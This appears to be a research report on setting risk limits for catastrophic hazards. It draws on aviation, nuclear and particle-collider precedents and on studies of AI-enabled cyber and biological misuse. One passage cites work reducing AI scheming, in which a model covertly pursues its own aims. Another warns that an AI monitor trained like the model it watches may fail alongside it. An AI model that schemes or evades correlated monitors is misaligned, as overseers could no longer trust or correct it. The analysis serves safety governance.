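The main argument for requiring a risk to be mitigable is that a limit changes nothing if nobody can act on it. Suppose the haulage directors set a limit of 1 in 1,000 a year on the chance of an earthquake at the depot. If geologists then raise their estimate to 1 in 500, the directors can't reduce the risk. Under Boultwood and Duncan's cycle, they would have to accept it and raise their appetite to match. The limit would then follow the geologists' estimate without affecting anything the firm does. It might also do harm, because managers who see one limit move whenever the risk exceeds it may stop taking the others seriously.

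This is a good reason not to set a limit on the probability of an inescapable event, but a much weaker reason to leave out created hazards, since the directors can always stop sending tankers past the reservoir. If they included only risks they could mitigate without stopping the activity, they would leave out the risks for which the decision to stop matters most.

The requirement can also cause harm if it is too easy to meet. Suppose the directors may set an appetite for a risk only if it is "at least partly mitigable", and a manager puts up a sign by the reservoir asking drivers to slow down. A few drivers probably will, so the risk counts as partly mitigable. It gets an owner and a row in the quarterly report, and tankers keep using the road. If the directors had admitted that they had no real safeguard, they might have closed the road.

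A sign is a weak safeguard even by the ordinary standards of safety engineering. Ziosi and colleagues describe the usual hierarchy, which puts inherently safe design first, then guards and protective devices, then information for users. Guards can fail and people can ignore information, whereas protection built into the design is more likely to last. Ziosi and colleagues worry that fragile safeguards on AI models will create unjustified confidence and lead developers to release models they should hold back.

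Something similar may have happened at BP. Tony Hayward, who became chief executive in 2007, promised to make safety his top priority, and his new rules required staff to put lids on their coffee cups while walking. In 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded. Kaplan and Mikes use the story to show that rules for everyday conduct don't prevent such disasters. It's one anecdote, and the lids didn't cause the explosion, but a company can have many working safeguards and still have none against the risk that matters.

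Expert opinion on AI also suggests that requiring a risk to be partly mitigable is a weak test. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 risks, under business as usual and if governments and organisations made pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce them. Even with those efforts, the experts gave every risk at least a 5% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030, and gave weapons and cyberattacks 12%. These are judgements about hypothetical measures, and stronger measures might reduce the risks further. But if the estimates are roughly right, a risk could be partly mitigable and still be far above any limit most people would accept.

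The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds no established mechanism for validating developers' decisions to accept a risk before they release a model, so outsiders have no reliable way to catch a token safeguard in time.

### How much does a safeguard reduce the risk?

A simple formula shows why it isn't enough to know that a safeguard does *something*:

residual risk = inherent risk × (1 − effectiveness)

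Effectiveness is the share of the risk that the safeguard removes. Suppose the inherent chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 100 a year.

| Effectiveness of the safeguard | Residual risk each year |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 200 |
| 90% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 99% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 99.9% | 1 in 100,000 |

If the directors know only that the mitigation is between 50% and 99.9% effective, the highest possible residual risk is 500 times the lowest. With a threshold of 1 in 1,000, the residual risk could be anywhere from a hundredth of the threshold to five times the threshold.

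Averaging the two estimates doesn't help much. If they think the safeguard is equally likely to be 50% or 99.9% effective, the average residual risk is about 1 in 400. That is still about half the risk they would face if the safeguard were only 50% effective, because nearly all of the average comes from that case.

High effectiveness is also hard to demonstrate. To be 95% confident that a safeguard fails less than one time in ten, testers need about 30 trials without a failure. For one in a thousand, they need about 3,000. The trials also have to resemble real use, which is hard to arrange when the danger comes from people who will look for what the testers missed. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) cites work by OpenAI and Apollo Research that reduced scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues its own aims, from over 10% to under 1%. The behaviour appeared about 90% less often, but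 the chance of a catastrophe may not fall by the same proportion.

Adding safeguards can help. If two safeguards are each 90% effective and fail independently, only 1% of the risk gets past both, and the residual risk falls from 1 in 1,000 with one safeguard to 1 in 10,000 with two. If whatever defeats one always defeats the other, the residual risk stays at 1 in 1,000. So the directors also have to know how the safeguards' failures are related.

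The formula assumes that the inherent risk stays the same, but an organisation that trusts its safeguards may take on more risk. The UK government's current *Orange Book* presents this as a benefit of effective control. Suppose the haulage firm believes its new tanks are 90% effective and doubles the number of trips past the reservoir. If the tanks are only 50% effective, the chance of a spill is 1 in 100, the same as before the firm bought them.

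Doubt about safeguards is therefore also a measurement problem. A firm may know the inherent risk precisely and still be unable to tell whether the residual risk is over its limit. Directors who insist on *confident* mitigation are asking for a measurement of the safeguard, so many risks that fail the second prerequisite will do so for the same reason that others fail the first. The directors don't always need an exact figure, though. If the inherent risk is 1 in 100 and they are sure the safeguard is at least 90% effective, they know the residual risk is at most 1 in 1,000. Gan does something similar for AI by asking whether a guarantee holds at the lowest productivity of safety research that a regulator can't rule out.

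### A limit for each combination

The form of the limit can depend on whether people can measure the risk and whether they can reduce it. The figures here are illustrative.

| | Partly mitigable | Not mitigable except by stopping |
|---|---|---|
| **Measurable** | *Staff turnover.* A numerical range, such as 2% to 5% a year, with a remedy if the figure leaves it | *A satellite launch on a hired rocket with a long flight record.* A numerical rule on whether to proceed: no launch if more than 1 in 50 of the rocket's flights have failed |
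| **Not measurable** | *A terrorist attack on a public building.* Required safeguards: the building stays shut unless it has vehicle barriers and has held an evacuation drill in the past six months | *The release of a self-spreading organism that nobody has studied or could recall.* A ban until somebody can estimate or contain the harm |

The satellite's owner can insure the launch but can't improve somebody else's rocket, so the only decision is whether to fly. The managers of the public building don't know how likely an attack is, but they can check the barriers and the date of the last drill. For the organism, there is neither a useful estimate of the risk nor a safeguard. An appetite statement that required both would omit this case, although its limit is the simplest of the four.

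A risk's position in the table can change. A field study might make the harm from the organism measurable, and a sterile strain might make it mitigable. A ban should therefore state what evidence would justify lifting it. The right-hand column applies only to hazards that an organisation creates. A limit cannot control a hazard that nobody can avoid, make less likely or make less damaging.

### Irreversible harm

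The table leaves out whether anyone can undo the harm, which is a separate matter. A haulage firm can count fatal crashes and fit speed limiters to prevent them, but each death is permanent. Damage to its reputation is much harder to measure, but the firm may recover from it within a few years. Irreversibility also differs from severity, since the firm could eventually rebuild after a £9 million fire.

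Irreversible harm rules out some kinds of safeguard. The 2004 *Orange Book* divides controls into preventive, directive, corrective and detective. Directive controls are instructions, such as a requirement to wear protective clothing. Corrective controls help an organisation recover from a loss, and detective controls, such as stock checks, reveal a loss after it happens. Under the guide, detective controls are appropriate only when the organisation can accept the loss. A safeguard that is adequate for theft may therefore be worthless against a permanent catastrophe, which leaves mainly preventive and directive controls.

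A firm also has more reason to delay when a disaster would be permanent, because it couldn't undo the disaster but can usually proceed later. But delay can do permanent harm too. If a company holds back a vaccine for a year, some people may die who would have lived.

A monthly or yearly limit also lets the total chance of harm keep growing, which matters when the harm can happen only once and is permanent. In Gan's illustration, a hazard of 1% a month adds up to a chance of about 11% over a year. Over five years it would be about 45%, even if the organisation never exceeded its monthly limit. For a risk like this, directors would need to limit the total chance over the life of the activity, and stop the activity once it reached that limit.

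## How do other fields set limits for disasters with little or no track record?

Aviation and nuclear regulators set limits on disasters that are too rare for their frequency to be measured directly. Engineers estimate the chance of a disaster from the failure rates of parts that fail more often, such as valves and pumps, and regulators add rules that don't depend on the estimate. Physicists who build particle colliders have faced a harder case, because the disaster people feared had never happened and they had no failure rates of parts from which to estimate its chance.

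### One in a billion per flight-hour

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires, when it certifies an airliner, that a catastrophic failure of the airliner's systems be "extremely improbable" and that no single failure can cause one. A catastrophic failure is one that would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the airliner. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), which is guidance and not law, interprets "extremely improbable" as an average probability on the order of 1 in a billion or less per flight-hour. This limit applies separately to each way a catastrophic failure could happen, not to the airliner as a whole.

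The figure comes from British regulators who were certifying Concorde and later airliners. They derived it in three steps:

1. In the 1960s, they put the rate of severe accidents at about 1 per million flight-hours.
2. They estimated that about 10% of these accidents came from the aeroplane's systems, so a new design should have fewer than 1 such accident per 10 million flight-hours.
3. Adding up every possible catastrophic failure was impractical. They assumed that an aeroplane had no more than 100 of them and gave each an equal share, which was 1 in a billion.

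So the limit rests on the accident record of the time, a rough percentage and a convenient round number. An aeroplane with 300 possible catastrophic failures, each exactly at the limit, would have three times the intended total risk. The FAA doesn't treat the limit as a target for the accident rate. It has kept the limit because aeroplanes designed this way have turned out to be acceptably safe, a justification that isn't available for a new technology.

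The FAA doesn't accept a calculated probability of 1 in a billion as sufficient if experience suggests that the failure can happen. A manufacturer also can't normally avoid the ban on single failures by showing that a part is extremely reliable.

The FAA has also dealt with risks it couldn't measure. Whether a broken escape slide or emergency light kills anybody depends on how an evacuation unfolds, and evacuations vary too much to calculate a probability. The FAA therefore exempts some of this equipment from the probability limit and requires particular design features or reliability tests instead.

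### Unacceptable, tolerable and broadly acceptable

The British approach to nuclear risk grew out of a public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station. Sir Frank Layfield, who led the inquiry, recommended in 1986 that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) publish guidelines on tolerable risk, and HSE (1988) did so. The scheme has three regions. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's draft *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026) gives the boundaries between them as a person's annual chance of being killed.

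| Region | Worker | Member of the public |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 | Above 1 in 10,000 |
| Tolerable | Between the two boundaries | Between the two boundaries |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in 1,000,000 | Below 1 in 1,000,000 |

For deaths from radiation accidents alone, ONR uses 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000,000 a year for everyone, on or off the site.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives ONR's figures for the public "per plant-year", but they apply to one individual. A plant that exposed each of a million neighbours to a 1 in a million annual risk of death would kill one person a year on average. That average could also come from a single accident every thousand years that killed a thousand people. ONR therefore has a separate measure for accidents that kill 100 or more people, with boundaries at 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10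 million a year for the whole site.

The draft would replace ONR's *Safety Assessment Principles for Nuclear Facilities* (2014), and ONR expects the final version in December 2026 (*Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles*, 2026). The numerical changes that ONR (2026) lists in its consultation document concern radiation doses, not the risk of death from accidents. These boundaries may still change, because ONR plans to revise its framework after a government panel reports on tolerable risk.

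A plant in the tolerable region may still need more precautions. British law requires employers to protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable", which regulators usually express as reducing risks as low as reasonably practicable, or ALARP. An operator has to take a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Suppose a valve costs £100,000 and would prevent £60,000 of harm on average. An ordinary cost-benefit comparison would reject it, but ALARP would probably require it. If the valve cost £10 million, the operator could refuse. There is no fixed point between these at which a cost becomes grossly disproportionate, though the government plans to define the term in legislation, according to Reed Smith's *UK government issues comprehensive reforms on nuclear regulation*.

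The legal duty has no lower cut-off, but below 1 in 1,000,000, ONR stops spending its inspectors' time on further improvements if it finds the estimate credible. ONR may let an old plant run above the upper boundary, in the "unacceptable" range, if the operator has no reasonably practicable way to reduce the risk soon and has a clear plan to reduce it later. Otherwise, ONR considers shutting the plant down.

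ALARP can work when nobody knows the risk precisely. An operator can often tell that a second barrier would help without knowing whether the risk is 1 in 20,000 or 1 in 200,000. ONR also lets inspectors concentrate on the hazard (the harm that could happen) when they are unsure of the probability. But the upper boundary is for risks that stay too high after every practicable precaution, and comparing a risk with that boundary requires an estimate of the risk.

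Both regulators also stop operators from making a dangerous period look safe by averaging it with a safer one. If a failure is dangerous only during landing, the FAA wants the risk to meet the limit during landing, not on average over the whole flight. ONR doesn't let a nuclear operator justify a week of unusually risky repairs solely by averaging the risk over a year.

### How many tests would it take?

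The most direct way to check whether a system meets a limit of 1 in a million would be to run it many times and count the failures. If there are none, a simple rule gives the highest plausible failure rate.

Suppose each trial has a chance *p* of failure and the trials are independent. The chance of getting through *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95% confident, testers rule out any value of *p* that would have produced a clean run less than 5% of the time. They solve:

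(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

When *p* is small, the left side is close to e^(−*pn*), so *pn* is about 3.0, the natural logarithm of 20. The upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 3/*n*, which gives the earlier figure of 3,000 trials for a failure rate of 1 in 1,000.

| Claim, with 95% confidence | Trials needed without a failure | Time needed at one trial a minute |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 in a million | 3 million | Nearly 6 years |
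| Less than 1 in a billion | 3 billion | About 5,700 years |

If one trial fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, and the testers need over 50% more trials to make the same claim.

A thousand airliners, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need a thousand years to accumulate 3 billion flight-hours. The design would be obsolete long before then, and the testing would put passengers at risk. The FAA also accepts that exhaustive testing of a complex system may be impossible, because nobody can list all the states it could be in. For such systems, it lets manufacturers rely partly on a disciplined development process, in which they check that the requirements are complete and that the design meets them.

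### Building up from parts

When a disaster has rarely or never happened, engineers split it into smaller failures that they can count. A fault tree starts with the disaster and works backwards to the combinations of failures that could cause it. An event tree starts with one failure and traces what could happen next, branching at each safeguard depending on whether it works.

The FAA gives an example of a fault tree for a failure that happens only if two parts both fail. The first part has a failure rate of 1 in 10 million per hour. The second, a backup, has a failure rate of 4 in a million per hour, and its failure could go unnoticed for up to 1,000 hours, the time between checks.

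| | Failure rate per hour | Hours exposed | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main part | 1 in 10 million | 2.5 (one flight) | 2.5 in 10 million |
| Backup | 4 in a million | 1,000 (between checks) | 4 in 1,000 |
| Both | | | 1 in a billion |

By the 3/*n* rule, a manufacturer would need about 30 million hours of failure-free operation to support the main part's rate and 750,000 hours to support the backup's. It can collect those hours if thousands of aeroplanes use the same parts, but it would need 3 billion flights to support the combined figure directly.

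The FAA would still reject this design because the backup has a 4 in 1,000 chance of having already failed unnoticed, and the FAA's limit is 1 in 1,000. The manufacturer could meet this limit by having mechanics check the backup every 250 hours. The extra rule means that approval doesn't depend entirely on one multiplication.

Multiplying the probabilities of failures is only right if the failures are independent. In an invented example, a nuclear reactor loses outside power once in 10 years, its diesel generators fail to start 1 time in 1,000, and its last cooling pump fails 1 time in 100. An event tree that multiplies these figures gives a 1 in a million chance each year of losing all cooling. But if a flood that would disable all three comes once in 10,000 years, the true chance is about a hundred times higher. Something similar happened at Fukushima in 2011, when an earthquake cut off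 outside power and the tsunami that followed flooded most of the backup generators.

The FAA therefore counts several failures as one unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. Engineers look for shared causes by checking which parts sit close together in the aeroplane, which parts a burst tyre or a fire could damage, and whether the same design or maintenance mistake could affect more than one part.

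A tree also has to include every important failure, and its data have to come from parts used in much the same way. People are harder to include than parts, and the FAA doesn't think manufacturers can yet put numbers on pilots' mistakes. Boeing assumed that pilots of its 737 MAX would quickly correct an automatic system if it wrongly pushed the nose down. Two of the aeroplanes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Congress instructed that manufacturers clearly document failure modes and how long pilots take to respond to them, and the FAA carried out this instruction in its 2024 guidance.

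### Practical elimination

Nuclear plants rely on layers of protection, so that if one fails, the next can stop the accident or limit the damage. In a few kinds of accident, the later layers would be useless. If a reactor's pressure vessel burst, for example, the emergency cooling system might be unable to cool the core, and radioactive material could escape before anybody had time to evacuate.

Regulators want designers to "practically eliminate" such accidents. In its draft, ONR applies the rule to any sequence of events that could lead to a large or early release. A large release is one that would require off-site protective measures with no limit on their duration or area. An early release is one that happens before those measures could take effect.

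A designer can satisfy the rule by showing either that the sequence is physically impossible or that the safety measures make it extremely unlikely, "with a high degree of confidence". As an example of the first, some reactors have containment buildings filled with nitrogen, because hydrogen from damaged fuel can't burn without oxygen. For the second, ONR wants both a very low calculated frequency and engineering evidence that the protections would work.

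Practical elimination is in effect a rule on whether to proceed, for accidents that nobody can mitigate once they have begun. Applying it requires understanding the hazard. Engineers can rule out a hydrogen fire because they understand combustion very well. Without that knowledge, they couldn't claim to have eliminated the danger, however many precautions they took. The rule isn't universal, since ONR accepts that a full demonstration may be disproportionate for some facilities.

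### Could a particle collider destroy the Earth?

In 1999, Brookhaven National Laboratory was preparing to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, which smashes atomic nuclei together. Some people worried that it might create a "strangelet", a hypothetical lump of matter that could convert everything it touched into more of itself. There was no accident record, and a fault tree would not have helped because the question was about the laws of physics, not whether a part would break.

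Physicists made two kinds of argument that the collider was safe. The theoretical argument was that dangerous strangelets probably can't exist, and that a collider would be a poor place to make them. The empirical argument was that cosmic rays have been hitting the Moon for billions of years, sometimes at higher energies than the collider's, without destroying it.

The Moon is an imperfect substitute for a collider because a strangelet made by a cosmic ray would hit the Moon at great speed and might break up, whereas one made in a collider could be almost at rest. Arnon Dar, Alvaro De Rújula and Ulrich Heinz therefore studied collisions between cosmic rays in space. Slow strangelets from those collisions would eventually fall into stars and make them explode, so the number of exploding stars limits how often this can happen. They calculated that the chance of a catastrophe at the collider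 was below 1 in 50 million.

Adrian Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, objected in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2004) that people had accepted this figure as reassuring without asking what it meant. With about 6 billion people in the world, a 1 in 50 million chance of killing everyone means 120 expected deaths, and no laboratory would get permission for an experiment that it expected to kill 120 people. The most cautious bound from the physicists who reviewed the collider for Brookhaven allowed 60,000 expected deaths.

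Kent then calculated a limit consistent with how regulators treat radiation. The chance of catastrophe would have to be no more than about 1 in 1,000 trillion a year, even if future generations were given no weight. He thought there was a respectable case for a far lower limit if they were included.

Kent objected to the bounds, not to the collider. An upper bound is the highest risk that the evidence allows, and the real risk may be far smaller or zero. The Brookhaven reviewers relied mainly on their theoretical arguments, which they thought ruled out a catastrophe. But Kent's calculation makes it hard to defend 1 in 50 million as a limit for this kind of disaster. The figure sounds tiny because people compare it with risks to one person. The calculation also suggests that the physicists had a measurement but no agreed risk appetite to compare it with.

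### When the argument itself may be wrong

No cosmic-ray calculation could support a figure like 1 in 1,000 trillion by itself, because the chance of a mistake in the calculation is much larger than that. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg develop this point in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), with the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva as their test case. When experts calculate that a disaster has a 1 in a billion chance, they mean that this is the chance *if their argument is sound*. The theory could be wrong, the model could leave something out, or somebody could have made an arithmetical slip. The full probability is:

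P(disaster) = P(disaster if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if it is flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose the argument puts the risk at 1 in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, in which case the risk would be 1 in 1,000.

| | Chance of this case | Risk in this case | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The argument is sound | 999 in 1,000 | 1 in a billion | About 1 in a billion |
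| The argument is flawed | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| Total | | | About 1 in a million |

The total is about a thousand times the figure that the experts calculated, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that they were wrong. Refining their calculation until it gave 1 in a trillion would hardly change the total, so they would do better to look for mistakes or find a second argument. If a second argument were just as reliable and failed independently of the first, the chance that both were flawed would be 1 in a million, and the total would fall to about 2 in a billion. Two arguments that share a theory could easily fail together, because an error in the theory could undermine both.

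Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg used journal retraction rates to estimate roughly how often scientific arguments are flawed. The true rate is probably higher, because many mistakes never lead to a retraction. The risk of disaster if the argument is flawed is even harder to estimate. A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion, so an error in the collider calculations wouldn't by itself be a reason to expect strangelets. If the risk were 1 in a billion whether or not the argument was sound, a flaw would make no difference to the total risk.

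The formula therefore limits how low a risk anyone can claim, though it doesn't measure the risk itself. To claim a risk below 1 in a billion, experts need either extraordinary confidence in their argument or a good reason to think the risk would be small even if the argument were wrong. Ord and his co-authors thought that the Large Hadron Collider's safety report did not settle the matter by itself, and they asked for more work on both quantities.

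The same problem affects the aviation limit, since engineers surely make mistakes in more than one safety analysis in a billion. But when an aeroplane crashes, investigators can find the mistake and regulators can ground the rest of the fleet. Over many years, this has corrected errors in the original calculations, but nobody could correct a mistake about strangelets after it led to a disaster.

### What carries over to AI

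Koessler and colleagues use the aviation and nuclear limits as examples for frontier AI. They prefer risk thresholds to capability thresholds in principle, but think estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable for deciding whether a developer may proceed, so they recommend using risk thresholds mainly to help choose capability thresholds. They point out that US nuclear regulators also use risk figures indirectly, to decide which safety measures are adequate.

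Aviation's numbers depend on designs that stay the same long enough for failure data to accumulate. The FAA certifies a particular airliner design, and a manufacturer that changes the design has to reassess its safety. AI developers replace their models often, so a long safe record with one model may be weak evidence that the next is safe. Ziosi and colleagues attribute the lack of stable scientific consensus on frontier AI to this pace of change.

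A fault tree also requires a list of the ways a system can fail. A valve can stick open, stick shut or leak, but what a general-purpose AI model does depends on its instructions and the tools people connect to it. Ziosi and colleagues consider the methods for anticipating misuse immature. Any risk missing from the list adds nothing to the calculated total, so an incomplete tree makes the system look safer than it is.

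Misuse differs mainly in that someone is trying to cause the harm. Aviation safety analysis covers outside events such as lightning and bird strikes, but the standard definition of an "event" excludes sabotage, according to training material from Sassofia (2023). ONR likewise has separate principles for security. In the FAA's example, the main part and the backup fail together once in a billion flights because two unlikely failures have to coincide. A saboteur could disable the backup and then break the main part, so their failure rates would no longer matter.

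An adversary also undermines the 3/*n* rule. AI developers can run 3 million automated tests much more cheaply than an airline can fly 3 million hours, so the number of trials may not be the main obstacle. But if the tests are all variations on a hundred ideas, they may provide little more evidence than a hundred trials, and no evidence of how the system would hold up against an attacker with a different idea.

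The rules that don't depend on exact probabilities carry over better to AI. An AI developer could require that no single safeguard failure lead to a catastrophe. It could treat two safeguards as one until somebody shows they fail independently, which would matter if it used one AI model to monitor another trained on similar data. Where it couldn't estimate a probability, it could require particular protections instead, as the FAA does with escape equipment. It could also adopt ALARP with an upper limit, as in the British scheme.

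The formula for flawed arguments also applies to AI, where it is likely to matter more than for colliders because the theory is much weaker. Suppose a developer argues that a model has a 1 in a million chance of causing a catastrophe, but there is a 1 in 10 chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1 in 100 chance of a catastrophe if it is. The total risk is then about 1 in 1,000, so the developer couldn't use the argument to show that the model meets any stricter limit.

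## How well can catastrophic misuse of AI be measured and reduced?

Criminals attack computer networks often enough that researchers have some data for estimating how AI changes the damage. Biological attacks are so rare that almost no such data exist, so researchers study parts of the problem in laboratories instead. For both kinds of attack, developers can test whether a safeguard blocks the misuse their testers thought of, but estimating how much the safeguard lowers the chance of a catastrophe is much harder.

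### From actors to harm

Before misuse causes harm, somebody has to want to attack, make an attempt, get through every step and then do damage. Risk modellers multiply these links:

expected harm per year = actors × attempts per actor × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

The chance of success is itself a product, because the attacker has to get through each step in turn.

Suppose 100 criminal groups each try to extort money from 20 companies a year, 5% of the attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $500,000. The expected harm is $50 million a year. AI could increase any of these numbers by drawing in people who previously lacked the skills, speeding up attempts, making them more likely to succeed, or helping attackers find richer victims. If, with AI, each group made 30 attempts a year and 8% succeeded, the expected harm would be $120 million, so the marginal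 risk from AI would be $70 million a year. A test of whether a model can write malicious code covers only a small part of this calculation.

| Link | Cyber attacks | Biological attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Actors and attempts | Police and security companies count the attacks they detect, but the number of groups is uncertain | Too few known cases to give a useful rate |
| Success at each step | Some case studies, though failed attacks mostly go unreported | Laboratory trials on a few steps, mostly with novices |
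| Harm per success | Records of ransoms and repair costs, which change a lot from year to year | Natural epidemics, which are only a rough guide to a deliberate release |

### Nine models of cyber attacks

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) modelled nine types of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. They first used public data, case studies and expert review to estimate the yearly losses from each type if attackers had no useful help from AI. They then estimated how each step leading to those losses would change if attackers had an AI model that could solve particular hacking tasks. The tasks came from two benchmarks (standard sets of test problems), one with 40 puzzles from hacking competitions and the other with 40 real software vulnerabilities.

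No data connect solving a puzzle with robbing a company, so Murray and colleagues relied on expert judgement. They approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to work on one scenario, ransomware attacks on small firms. For each factor and each level of task difficulty, the experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between those two values. They discussed their answers in a workshop and revised them. A computer repeatedly drew random values from the experts' ranges and multiplied them to produce a range for the yearly losses.

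This required about 50 sets of estimates from each expert. For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues used a language model that played five different experts. On the ransomware scenario, where they could compare the model with the humans, its probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The humans' estimate of the increase in total risk was sometimes more than ten times as large as the model's.

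With the best AI available in October 2025, expected losses rose in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all for amateur phishing. They fell for state espionage and for ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts explained that AI tools might get in the way of skilled attackers. But part of the fall was probably an artefact, because their ranges were narrower than the baseline's and so left out some of the rare, very large losses that pull up an average.

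Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They think the models are more useful for comparing scenarios and showing where experts disagree. The models also leave out how defenders would respond, so the estimated losses could be too high.

Murray and colleagues suggest modelling extreme losses separately because an average can hide a rare disaster. They also note that decision-makers may prefer to know the probability that harm exceeds a given amount. Their method has trouble with attacks that have never happened, because the baseline for these is zero and multiplying it by any amount of AI help still gives zero.

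A later model in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) uses much the same calculation. It multiplies the number of attacks, the chance of success and the harm per success, then subtracts the baseline, so it needs the same scarce data. AI models have meanwhile improved. According to *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), they have carried out multistep attacks by themselves in test networks without active defences, but cannot yet complete a whole attack alone against a well-defended target.

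### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

For biology, the most informative experiment so far is a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). It recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025 with the safety classifiers switched off. Over eight weeks, participants worked alone on five tasks that resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as a stand-in. The staff who assessed their samples did not know who had used AI.

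The main test was whether people completed three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference could easily be due to chance, but the trial was too small to rule out substantial help from AI. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. With so few successes, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

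Their other results suggest that AI helped a little. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3% of the internet group, and more of the AI group reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. In an unplanned analysis, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by 1.4. The 95% range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have made people less successful, or more than doubled their chances.

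Most forecasters had expected a bigger effect. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 77 people before the results came out, including virologists, biosecurity experts and superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions. The median forecast for the AI group was 27% overall and 40% among the virologists.

One explanation is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people acquire only by practice. Another is that the AI gave bad advice. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, looked for evidence in the participants' chats and notebooks from the DNA assembly task. Only 29 people in the AI group had used the right materials and the right method, and 12 of those 29 (41%) completed the task. The original analysis had compared those 12 with the 56 who requested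 the right materials, which suggested that most had failed at the hands-on work. But many of the 56 had also requested wrong materials and then used those.

Rodriguez and colleagues also found that AI models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled people. A repeat of the trial might therefore find that AI helps more, although nobody can know how the people who chose the wrong materials would have managed with the right ones.

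AI already makes novices much more accurate at biology tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices who had AI with novices who had only the internet. The AI group was 4.16 times as accurate, according to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026). Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that on a test of virology troubleshooting, novices with AI scored 28%, leading experts scored 22%, and the latest models scored 55% to 61% by themselves. The models may have outscored the novices with AI partly because they were newer, but novices also seem to have trouble using AI well, and they could improve with practice.

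A more recent trial is much less informative. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a test of whether the company's Beam model helped novices plan a biological attack more than a rival model, Kimi K3, did. The sample was small, one participant's result was a significant outlier, and nobody tried the plans in a laboratory. Reflection concluded that neither model materially helps novices, but a trial this small could easily miss a real effect. Reflection has begun physical laboratory trials for more capable models.

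Trials can also be too slow to keep pace with new models. Four new frontier models came out while Hong and colleagues were running theirs, according to METR (2026), a research organisation whose staff helped with the study. METR suggests running such trials about twice a year to check the quicker tests that developers use before each release. It also wants trials with experts, who are harder to recruit and whose success at new research is harder to define. This gap matters because AI may help experts too. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* points out that experts can use AI agents to test many more designs than before.

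### When help multiplies

A factor of 1.4 can compound over the several steps of an attack. Suppose a novice has a 1 in 10,000 chance of completing a five-step attack, which is about a 16% chance at each step. If AI multiplied the chance at every step by 1.4, it would multiply the chance of completing the attack by 1.4 to the power of five, or about 5.4.

| Help at each step | Effect over five steps | Chance of completing the attack |
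|---|---|---|
| 0.74 (low end of the trial's range) | 0.22 | 0.2 in 10,000 |
| 1.4 (central estimate) | 5.4 | About 5 in 10,000 |
| 2.62 (high end) | 123 | About 120 in 10,000 |

This calculation illustrates how uncertainty grows and is not a forecast. The baseline is invented, and the trial's tasks are not the steps of a real attack. The high end is 3.5 times the low end at one step, but more than 500 times over five steps. The range is this wide because all the steps share one factor, so an error at one step repeats at the others. If the help varied independently from step to step, high and low values would partly cancel, and the range would be roughly 1 to 20 in 10,000.

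The trial gives a reason to doubt that the factors for each task can be multiplied together. Over three tasks, a factor of 1.4 would compound to 2.7, but Hong and colleagues estimated only 1.32 for the three core tasks together, with a range of 0.69 to 2.35. People who are good at one task tend to be good at the others, so the people AI helps with one task may often still fail the next.

In *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, Olvera finds the number of steps reassuring. Seven steps with a 50% chance of success each give less than a 1% chance overall, and she argues that help with a few of them would leave the odds extremely low. But if AI raised the chance of success to 90% on three of the seven steps, the overall chance would rise from 0.8% to 4.6%. The attacker would still probably fail, but the risk would be almost six times as high.

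The calculation also assumes that one failure ends the attack, but the novices in the trial could try each task as often as they liked. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak) disputes how hard the steps are. It argues that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so it is dangerous to count on attackers' inexperience.

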